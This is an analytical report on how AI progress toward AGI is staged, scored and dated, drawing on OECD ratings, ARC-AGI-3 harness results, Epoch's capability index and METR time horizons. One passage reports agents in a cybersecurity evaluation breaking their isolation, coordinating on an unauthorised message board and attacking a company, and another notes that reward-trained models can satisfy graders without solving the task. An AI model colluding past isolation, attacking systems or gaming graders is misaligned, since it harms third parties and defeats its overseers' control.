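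Even a well-chosen task can measure the wrong ability. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. A model that cannot store new memories may seem to remember a project because its user has pasted the whole history into the prompt. This works for an afternoon, but it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Web search creates a similar problem. If a tester asks about a historical event and the system looks it up, the result shows how well it searches but little about its memory.

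The next decision is whom to compare the system with. DeepMind's 2023 levels use adults who already have the relevant skill, while the 2026 protocol uses a broad sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system could draft contracts better than 90% of the broad sample and still be worse than most lawyers. The 2026 protocol also requires people and AI systems to work with the same instructions and tools, since access to a tool such as a search engine can change how well a person does.

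The other two instruments make this comparison less strictly. The OECD admits that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, and lists this as something to fix. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test a sample of well-educated adults. They say a score of 100% represents mastery of all the tested dimensions, which is more than a college degree implies, so many graduates would presumably fall short of AGI on this measure.

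### Turning results into scores

On the OECD's scales, level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. The aim is to find the highest level at which AI performs reliably. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them.

However, the OECD describes the pass mark in two ways. Its methods chapter says that AI at a given level can simulate all aspects of the ability up to that level, while its ratings chapter requires only most aspects. The experts placed language models on the threshold between levels 2 and 3 for language because the models invented facts, reasoned poorly and could not keep learning. They rated the models at level 3 because the models met most of its other conditions, but under the stricter rule the models would have stayed at level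 2.

Systems with the same rating can also have little in common. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, are both rated level 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o has a strong memory for social information but no body or sense of identity. AIBO has a body and basic perception but is much worse at solving problems.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the following points, out of ten for each domain:

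| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The gains came mainly from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model earned any of the four points for avoiding invented facts, so all their retrieval points came from fluency tasks, such as listing many uses for a pencil. GPT-5 earned full marks for planning but none for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback.

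These scores describe models from 2023 and 2025, but other researchers still use them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) takes its AI scores from this work but leaves out vision and hearing because they fit neither of its two human variables. A planner who finds these scores in a recent paper needs to check when they were measured.

DeepMind's protocol would use percentiles instead of points. A system that outperformed 70% of the human sample on reasoning would be placed at the 70th percentile for reasoning. Every score would also need an estimate of uncertainty, partly because a model can give very different answers when a tester repeats the same task. Without that estimate, readers couldn't tell whether a small gap between two systems, or between a system and the human median, reflected a real difference.

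### Combining the scores

The OECD does not combine its ratings, so a reader who wants a single stage has to choose a rule. Its ratings for November 2024 make a useful example:

| Ability | Level | Systems that earned the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models and social robots |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic programs for narrow jobs such as logistics planning |
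| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing itself |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models and agents |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models |
| Vision | 3 | Vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

No single system had all nine ratings. AlphaZero, for example, cannot hold a conversation. The row describes what the field could do with many separate machines, so reading it as one system's profile would overstate how general AI was.

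A planner who still wants one label can get it from the ratings in several ways. The lowest-score rule takes the lowest rating. The average rule takes the mean, rounded to the nearest level. The majority rule takes the highest level that more than half of the abilities reach.

For the full row, the lowest score is 2. The average is 22 ÷ 9, or 2.44, which rounds to 2. Only four of the nine abilities reach level 3, so the majority rule also gives 2. All three rules give level 2, but the average and majority rules do so narrowly. If the planner leaves out manipulation and robotic intelligence, as Hendrycks and colleagues would, the average rises to 18 ÷ 7, or 2.57, and four of the remaining seven abilities reach level 3. The average and majority rules then give level 3, although no rating has changed.

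The result changes again for language models alone. They lead the field in language and knowledge, both at level 3, and the experts put them at level 2 for social interaction, creativity and metacognition. The OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a post by the team behind the indicators, puts them at level 1 for problem solving because they are brittle and invent facts. These six ratings average 2.17 (13 ÷ 6).

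| Ratings combined | Lowest score | Average | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine abilities | 2 | 2 (2.44) | 2 |
| Seven, without the two for robots | 2 | 3 (2.57) | 3 |
| Language models alone, six abilities | 1 | 2 (2.17) | 2 |

So a company could truthfully call the language models of late 2024 level 2, and a critic could call them level 1, even if both sides agreed on what the models could do.

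The average is also the hardest of the three to defend mathematically, because it treats level 3 on one scale as equal to level 3 on another, and the OECD's scales are not aligned that closely. Critical evaluation of knowledge appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale, but critical thinking appears only at level 5 of the language scale. The OECD says it may need to harmonise the scales on this point.

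The larger problem for any single label is jaggedness, the unevenness of AI ability. GPT-5's total of 57% is a poor guide to most of its abilities, since only one of its ten domain scores (hearing, at 60%) is within ten percentage points of the total. It got full marks in mathematics but zero in long-term memory storage, whereas an employer would expect a person of middling ability to remember yesterday's meeting.

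*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up domain scores because exceptional performance in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. (It quotes GPT-5's total as 58%, one point above the current figure.) Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system scoring 90% on their own measure with no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the full profile along with the total.

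The lowest-score rule avoids that mistake. It resembles Chojecki's requirement that a system pass in every family of abilities, and it suits claims of generality, which a single missing ability refutes. But it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero, hiding all the progress between them. It also would not help a regulator worried about misuse, since a model can be dangerous at a modest overall level, as Morris and colleagues warned. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI able to engineer a pandemic, or attack power grids and financial systems, could arrive before AGI.

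### One model with two scores

Changing the test conditions can shift a system's stage as much as changing the rule can. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of how AI copes with unfamiliar problems, published two scores for OpenAI's new model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another. If a law had set a stage boundary at 80%, Astra would have been below it under the first set of conditions and above it under the second.

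ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level of a game is (human actions ÷ AI actions)², with a maximum of 1. If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%.

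The two scores came from different harnesses, which are the scaffolding around a model, including its memory and tools. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to select which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

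| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the effort setting. Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

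A few weeks earlier, after an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly, OpenAI had explained why memory matters so much in these games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

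A skilled engineer can raise a score much further by building knowledge of a game into the harness. With a hand-made harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one in a test with Duke University. François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, therefore rules out harnesses designed for the benchmark. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. He also grants that different settings for different developers could make comparisons uneven.

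Astra's Standard score is better for comparing models from different developers. Its Provider Adapter score is probably closer to what customers will get, because OpenAI uses the same kind of memory settings in its own products. It is a mistake to compare one model's Provider Adapter score with another's Standard score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces this mistake in a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which TNW had published itself. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's Standard score of 62.7%.

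The human baseline also needs care because it has been described in different ways. In March 2026 The Decoder described it as the second-best of ten first-time players. In September ARC Prize described it as the median number of actions among people who completed a level, and found that Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels. The choice of baseline can change a score greatly because the formula squares the ratio of human to AI actions. If the second-best player took ten actions and the median player took 20, an AI that took 20 would score 25% against the second-best player and 100% against the median. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester would score 48%, although people have solved every game.

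ARC Prize did not call either result AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Small games can test only part of that ability, because they have fixed rules and definite goals, which many real problems lack. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, where Astra still fell well short.

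In April, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented the benchmark as an alarm for AGI. In that article, Chollet claimed only that a rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. On that reading, Astra's results are evidence of a large advance in learning unfamiliar games, but whether it has reached the last stage of the pathway is a separate question.

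### Who does the rating?

Developers have the best access to their systems but also a commercial interest in high scores. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement page for the model, listed an ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9%. According to TNW, Fortune compared saved copies of the page and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication. Astra's reported rate of invented facts went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. A rival model's reported score on a mathematics test went from 87.8% to 78% and finally to 83%.

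Some of the changes favoured rivals. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested requiring companies to explain any later revision. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical, and call it "benchmaxxing" when a company repeats a test under different conditions until its score improves.

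Although OpenAI was an interested party, its complaint about the official harness had merit. Its interests would also change if high scores triggered new legal duties. A company that advertises a high score to customers would then have reason to prefer a low one.

Outside evaluators have less to gain from any one model's success. ARC Prize published the lower score next to the higher one and has promised to keep reporting both. But it depends on developers for access and technical advice, and Chollet described "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" over how to test its models. An evaluator also benefits when its own test gets attention, and the launch page for Astra quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt praising the model.

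Having several evaluators with different tests helps. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, gave Astra the same score as its predecessor on the version of its Intelligence Index in use at the launch. The next day, the firm replaced that version with one that had harder tasks and more private questions. A planner who had seen only the older version's scores would have inferred no leap in ability, although the ARC-AGI-3 results suggested one.

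Expert panels can rate abilities that nobody has a good test for, and they can weigh conflicting results. But panels are slow, and their judgements are harder for outsiders to repeat. The OECD also has an interest in being the body that governments consult. Its introduction to the indicators calls it "uniquely positioned" to lead in AI assessment, and in a post, the OECD team half-jokingly answers "sort of" to the question of whether it claims to be the only one that knows what AI can do. As an intergovernmental organisation, though, the OECD answers to its member states, unlike a company or a private foundation.

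The OECD finished its ratings in November 2024, published them in June 2025 and planned a first update for early 2026. Early in 2026, its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* listed keeping the indicators current as a priority for the year. In July, the OECD's introduction still described the first full version as forthcoming, and no revised ratings seem to have appeared since.

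Policy analysts are already using the panel's old ratings. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratings from late 2024 as the baseline for its scenarios. Another OECD paper, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, maps the indicators to occupations to show which jobs AI may affect over the next five to ten years. The ratings predate OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, reasoning models from 2025 that the OECD had promised to assess in the next edition.

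## Does AI progress fall into distinct stages, in a fixed order?

A stage boundary could mark a jump in ability, a change in how systems work, or a point that systems must pass before they can go further. The move from generative models to reasoning models looks like a real but modest jump. Later boundaries are harder to find in the data, and some of OpenAI's levels have arrived out of order.

### Is there a jump?

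A single test stops measuring AI progress once models score close to 100%. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. If enough models have taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second is.

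The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(a_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ (its ECI value), $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $a_b$ is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

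Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. When the index was new, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. Developers can inflate a model's score by training for particular benchmarks, and a specialised model may score low even if it excels in its own field.

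These are some of the models that set a new record, from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026:

| Release | Model | ECI | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | Non-reasoning |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | Non-reasoning |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | Reasoning |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | Reasoning |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | Reasoning |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | Reasoning |
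| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | Reasoning |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | Reasoning |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | Reasoning |

In the 15 months after GPT-4, the record rose by less than four points. It then rose by 6.6 points on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The full o1 added another six points in December. No later record has beaten the previous one by more than 3.2 points.

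Epoch fitted separate straight lines to the records of non-reasoning and reasoning models. The first rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already about 4.7 points higher, or roughly nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. The lines' uncertainty ranges overlap on that date, so the size of the gap is only approximate.

Pairs of closely related models give cleaner evidence because they differ in fewer other ways. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as its V3. In Epoch's data, V3 scores 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of a Qwen3 model of the same size, and the "thinking" version scored 5.7 points more than the ordinary version. The 90% intervals do not overlap in either pair. Training a model to reason seems to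 raise its general score by about six points.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, dated the change to April 2024, five months before o1. In its best fit, the record grew by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The date is less certain than the speed-up, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch also required the two fitted lines to meet at the break, so the fit could not include a sudden jump. If the record did jump in September 2024, the fitted line probably had to start rising faster before then to reach the new level.

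The date assigned to one model may have added to the problem. Epoch gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and dated it to May 2024. Epoch's later table lists the May and September versions separately, at 127.2 and 132.7.

The earlier analysis also left out smooth exponential growth, which would need no boundary between stages. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) included it, fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall, but several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each measure taken alone. The data clearly show that progress has sped up, but they do not rule out a gradual acceleration.

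The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so its analysis could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A health ministry should not assume that AI medical advice improved as much over the same months.

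A faster trend may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 update, says progress will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. It may already have reached that share. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, says that over the past year later training has begun to overtake general pretraining as the most compute-intensive part of the process. Yet the June 2026 record was still slightly above Epoch's straight line.

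The shift from chatbots to agents has not produced a comparable change in the index. The record score has stayed close to a single trend line since the beginning of 2025, as companies made that shift. The index may be the wrong tool for detecting this boundary, since it does not measure how much access people give an agent.

### Why a test can jump when ability does not

The S-shaped curve explains how smooth progress can look like a leap. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.5. A model at 144 on the index would score about 5% on it, and a model at 156 about 95%. At a constant 14 points a year, the record index score would cover those 12 points in roughly ten months, and anyone watching only that benchmark would see a sudden jump in ability.

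Something like this happened with FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Between the two results, Epoch corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of a rise that large.

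Researchers had already argued about this effect in an earlier generation of models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, models performed near chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. Nobody could have predicted the improvement by extrapolating from the smaller models. The worry was that, if this were generally true, a developer might train a dangerous model without seeing any warning signs in earlier ones.

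Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method often created the jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens (words or parts of words) long and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, the chance of a perfect answer rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. The ability improves steadily, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the improvement in OpenAI's GPT-3 models looked much smoother. They also found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in a large collection of tests occurred under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing or otherwise discontinuous.

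Smoother scoring does not remove every apparent jump in ability. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models stayed near chance until their prediction error fell below a certain value, even with smoother scoring. Genewein and colleagues reasonably conclude only that at least some of the apparent jumps come from the metric.

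All-or-nothing scoring is still sometimes the right choice for a safety regulator. A break-in that requires ten steps fails if any one of them fails, so the intruder's overall success rate can rise suddenly even as the intruder gets gradually better at each step. Schaeffer and colleagues' result suggests tracking success on the separate steps, which may give an agency some warning before the whole attack starts to work.

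### Is there a change in kind?

Developers changed how they train and use language models between 2022 and 2026, but they kept most of the older machinery.

A generative language model starts with pretraining. The developer shows it a huge amount of text and has it predict each token from the ones before. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the total error

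$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The model is learning to imitate. If most people who write about a problem make the same mistake, pretraining rewards the model for repeating it.

To make a reasoning model, developers add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers they can check. In a simple version, the model writes 16 solutions to an equation and a program marks three of them correct. Training then makes the model more likely to take the kinds of steps in those three and less likely to take the kinds in the other 13. The developer no longer needs to supply human solutions. The model can find methods that nobody demonstrated, and it can learn to spend longer on hard problems because longer attempts succeed more often.

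An agent is a model running in a loop. Some of the tokens the model produces form a command, such as a search query or a line of code. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next command. Developers can also apply reinforcement learning to the whole loop, rewarding the model when it completes the task.

The move from imitation to reward is the strongest candidate for a change in kind, because it affects what can go wrong. A model trained for reward may learn to satisfy the program that grades its answers without solving the problem. But reward training was not new to AI, because AlphaGo had already used it to improve by playing against itself. In 2024, developers began applying it on a large scale to models that were already proficient in language.

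Epoch admits that its division between reasoning and non-reasoning models is not clean, because several changes came within a few months of each other. Developers increased reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power per question, and had them write out their reasoning. A law that defined a reasoning model by only one of these changes could miss a system that relied on the other two.

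New systems also use old methods. A reasoning model still produces one token after another, using what it learned in pretraining. An agent may look something up in a database that programmers designed decades ago. OpenAI's recent mathematical proofs depend heavily on Lean, a program that uses hand-written rules to check each logical step. Hand-written rules were the technique of the first stage in the six-stage history.

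Genewein and colleagues separate evolutions of the current method from paradigm shifts, such as a completely new architecture or way of training. By that standard, reasoning models and agents are probably evolutions. Both still have frozen parameters, so they do not learn permanently from anything after release. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among the missing ingredients of human-level AGI.

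Continual learning might be the most important boundary for a regulator, though neither OpenAI's levels nor DeepMind's has a stage for it. Rules that require testing before release assume that the system people use next year will be the one testers examined. That assumption is already weaker when a company adds new tools to a model, and it would be false for a system that kept changing itself through experience.

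### Does the order hold?

OpenAI's levels run from chatbots through reasoners, agents and innovators to organisations. If each level depended on the one before it, no system could skip a level, but some early systems did. Anthropic released Computer Use in October 2024 with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch classes as non-reasoning. Anthropic's first reasoning model in Epoch's list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out four months later, so the company had an agent (under OpenAI's looser definition) before a reasoner.

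Mathematics provides the best evidence about innovators, which have to produce something that nobody knew before. FrontierMath is extremely difficult, but it is weak evidence here because its problems have known answers. A near-perfect score shows strong problem-solving, which is level 2.

The early claims were unreliable. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found published solutions that the list's maintainer did not know about. Finding existing solutions would qualify as level 4 only if aiding invention were enough to reach that level.

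In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. By August the company had much stronger evidence. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (OpenAI) presents ten results on long-standing open problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that the company had published complete Lean proofs for all of them. Each result cost less than $2,000 in computing at OpenAI's own prices, but Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving them.

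On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. These figures don't give a success rate, because several manuscripts can concern one problem and the company chose what to publish.

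Nobody has verified most of these manuscripts in full. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release, because a sign error in one undermined the other two, and revised 14 more. It also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found only seven relevant and one formally verified.

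Even with a Lean proof, people have to check that the formal statements in the file match the claim in the paper, because Lean confirms only that the conclusion follows from those statements. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's most famous result, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid motion, did not correspond to the written proof. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

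Readability is another obstacle. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have thrown it out if he were a journal editor. Still, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable, though he also expects some serious errors.

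Several mathematicians suspect that the model also chose some of the questions, because the questions seemed too specialised for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. Choosing good questions is a large part of research, so the case for calling the model an innovator would be stronger if they are right. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this.

I think it would be too generous to count all 722 manuscripts in this record as discoveries, but waiting for experts to check every one would be too strict.

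 The ten results from August, with their complete Lean proofs, are already good evidence that an AI system can produce new mathematics.

The work did not require a level 3 agent, which Bloomberg described as a system that can act for a user over several days. OpenAI says the average result in the October release used about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. The Navier-Stokes proof took much longer, at 88 hours plus 17 for formalisation and checking, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. So a system can innovate within a few hours without being able to act for a user over several days.

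AI systems have done worse at innovation in machine learning, where a result needs judgement as well as proof. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases cannot establish a general limit, and stronger models have appeared since, but they show that the label "innovator" can fit AI in one field and not in another at about the same time.

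There are also early signs of level 5. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents coordinated on the scale of a large organisation, but nobody has shown that such a group could do the work of one, such as running a hospital or even a grocery chain. Still, a regulator who waited for level 5 before considering the risks of agent groups would have been too late for this incident.

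The abilities that define the levels may still tend to improve together. The ECI works as well as it does because models that are good at one kind of test are usually good at others, and a better base model improves reasoning, coding and tool use at once. But these abilities need not arrive in a fixed order, so planners cannot assume that level 4 is far away just because level 3 has not been reached.

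### Do generative models lead to general intelligence at all?

A staged pathway from generative models to AGI assumes that one leads to the other. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, disagrees, calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026).

One of his arguments, from talks in 2023, is that errors accumulate. If a model has a small chance $e$ of going wrong at each token and can never recover, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is right is $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never.

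This argument against language models relies on the assumption that a model can never recover from a mistake, which has become hard to defend. Reasoning models can notice a mistake and go back, and software can reject a faulty step. The August proofs came with a 249-page manuscript, which would be practically impossible to produce if errors accumulated without correction.

LeCun's broader objection is harder to dismiss. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal model that lets it plan by predicting and comparing the results of possible actions. Text describes the physical world only indirectly, so on this view a system trained mainly on text will lack much of what an animal learns by looking and moving. Success in mathematics does little to refute this, since proving a theorem doesn't require predicting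 the results of physical actions.

The opposing case is that developers can add what is missing. They have already added reinforcement learning, tools, images and longer memory to language models, and each time the models improved without developers having to start over. Predicting text may also require a model to learn something about the world the text describes. Genewein and colleagues are fairly optimistic about continued progress, but they do not claim that the current approach is enough. They report a relatively broad consensus that it will not reach human-level AGI, and they list robust world models among the main directions of research.

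The two sides therefore agree on more than their slogans suggest, but they disagree about whether world models and continual learning can be added to language models or need a different foundation. If LeCun is right, progress along the current path could stall before AGI, and a new path could start from systems that score badly on today's benchmarks. A government that monitored only language models might miss those early systems.

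In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) regard AGI as a contested area of research, not a milestone that a winning company can declare. They also reject the idea that the present commercial models were inevitable, since business models, interfaces and infrastructure influenced which kinds of AI were pursued. They argue that matching people in coding or translation shows specialised skill under well-defined conditions, but is little evidence of how a system would cope with conflicting goals and incomplete information. This is a fair warning about extrapolating from tests, although one model can now attempt a much wider range of tasks than earlier specialised software could.

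### Four routes beyond AGI

Genewein and colleagues also avoid a single ladder for what might come after AGI. They use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and set the bar for ASI much higher. An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They describe four routes from one to the other:

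- *Scaling* means more computing power, larger models and more data. It is the only route with enough history to fit a forecasting model, but nobody knows how far extra computing will keep producing extra ability, or how long the supply of good data will last.
- *Paradigm shifts* are new architectures or training methods. These are almost impossible to forecast, and developers will probably search for them harder if scaling stops working.
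- *Group agency* means that many AGI systems together achieve what none could alone, as a research institute outperforms any one of its scientists. A company might design such a group, or it might form through markets in which agents trade services.
- *Recursive improvement* means that AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Growth could explode, fade quickly or do anything in between.

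The routes can run in parallel, and progress on one may speed up the others. For example, more computing power would allow larger groups of agents, which could do more research into new training methods. There may already be some progress on the last route. Globaia cites a November 2026 estimate by METR that AI progress at Anthropic has about doubled in speed, and METR's warning that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

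Genewein and colleagues doubt that the arrival of AGI would be a single transformative step, and think a series of large changes in different fields of science and technology may be more likely. They treat intelligence as a continuum, and expect the first system that reaches the human median across most tasks to already be superhuman at many of them. They call ASI a clear step above AGI, but largely because they define ASI so demandingly, and progress from one to the other could still be gradual.

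Falling costs could also transform society without AI reaching a new stage. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, if recent trends continue, the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold annual decline, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A dangerous ability that only a few large companies can afford now could become available to almost anyone, even if the most advanced systems stayed at the same level on every scale.

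## How are dates attached to stages, and how have dated roadmaps fared?

Forecasters date the stages of AI mainly by extending a measured trend, modelling how AI will speed up AI research, or asking experts and other forecasters for estimates. All three methods need a recognisable stage boundary. A trend line can show when a score might reach a certain value, but someone still has to decide that this value marks the start of the stage.

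### Extending a trend

METR's time horizon is the trend that forecasters extend most often. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

1. METR assembles a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The current set has 228, and they take a person anywhere from a second to 30 hours.
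2. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no usable time, it relies on an expert's estimate.
3. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the length of the task. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
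5. METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates. The slope gives the doubling time.

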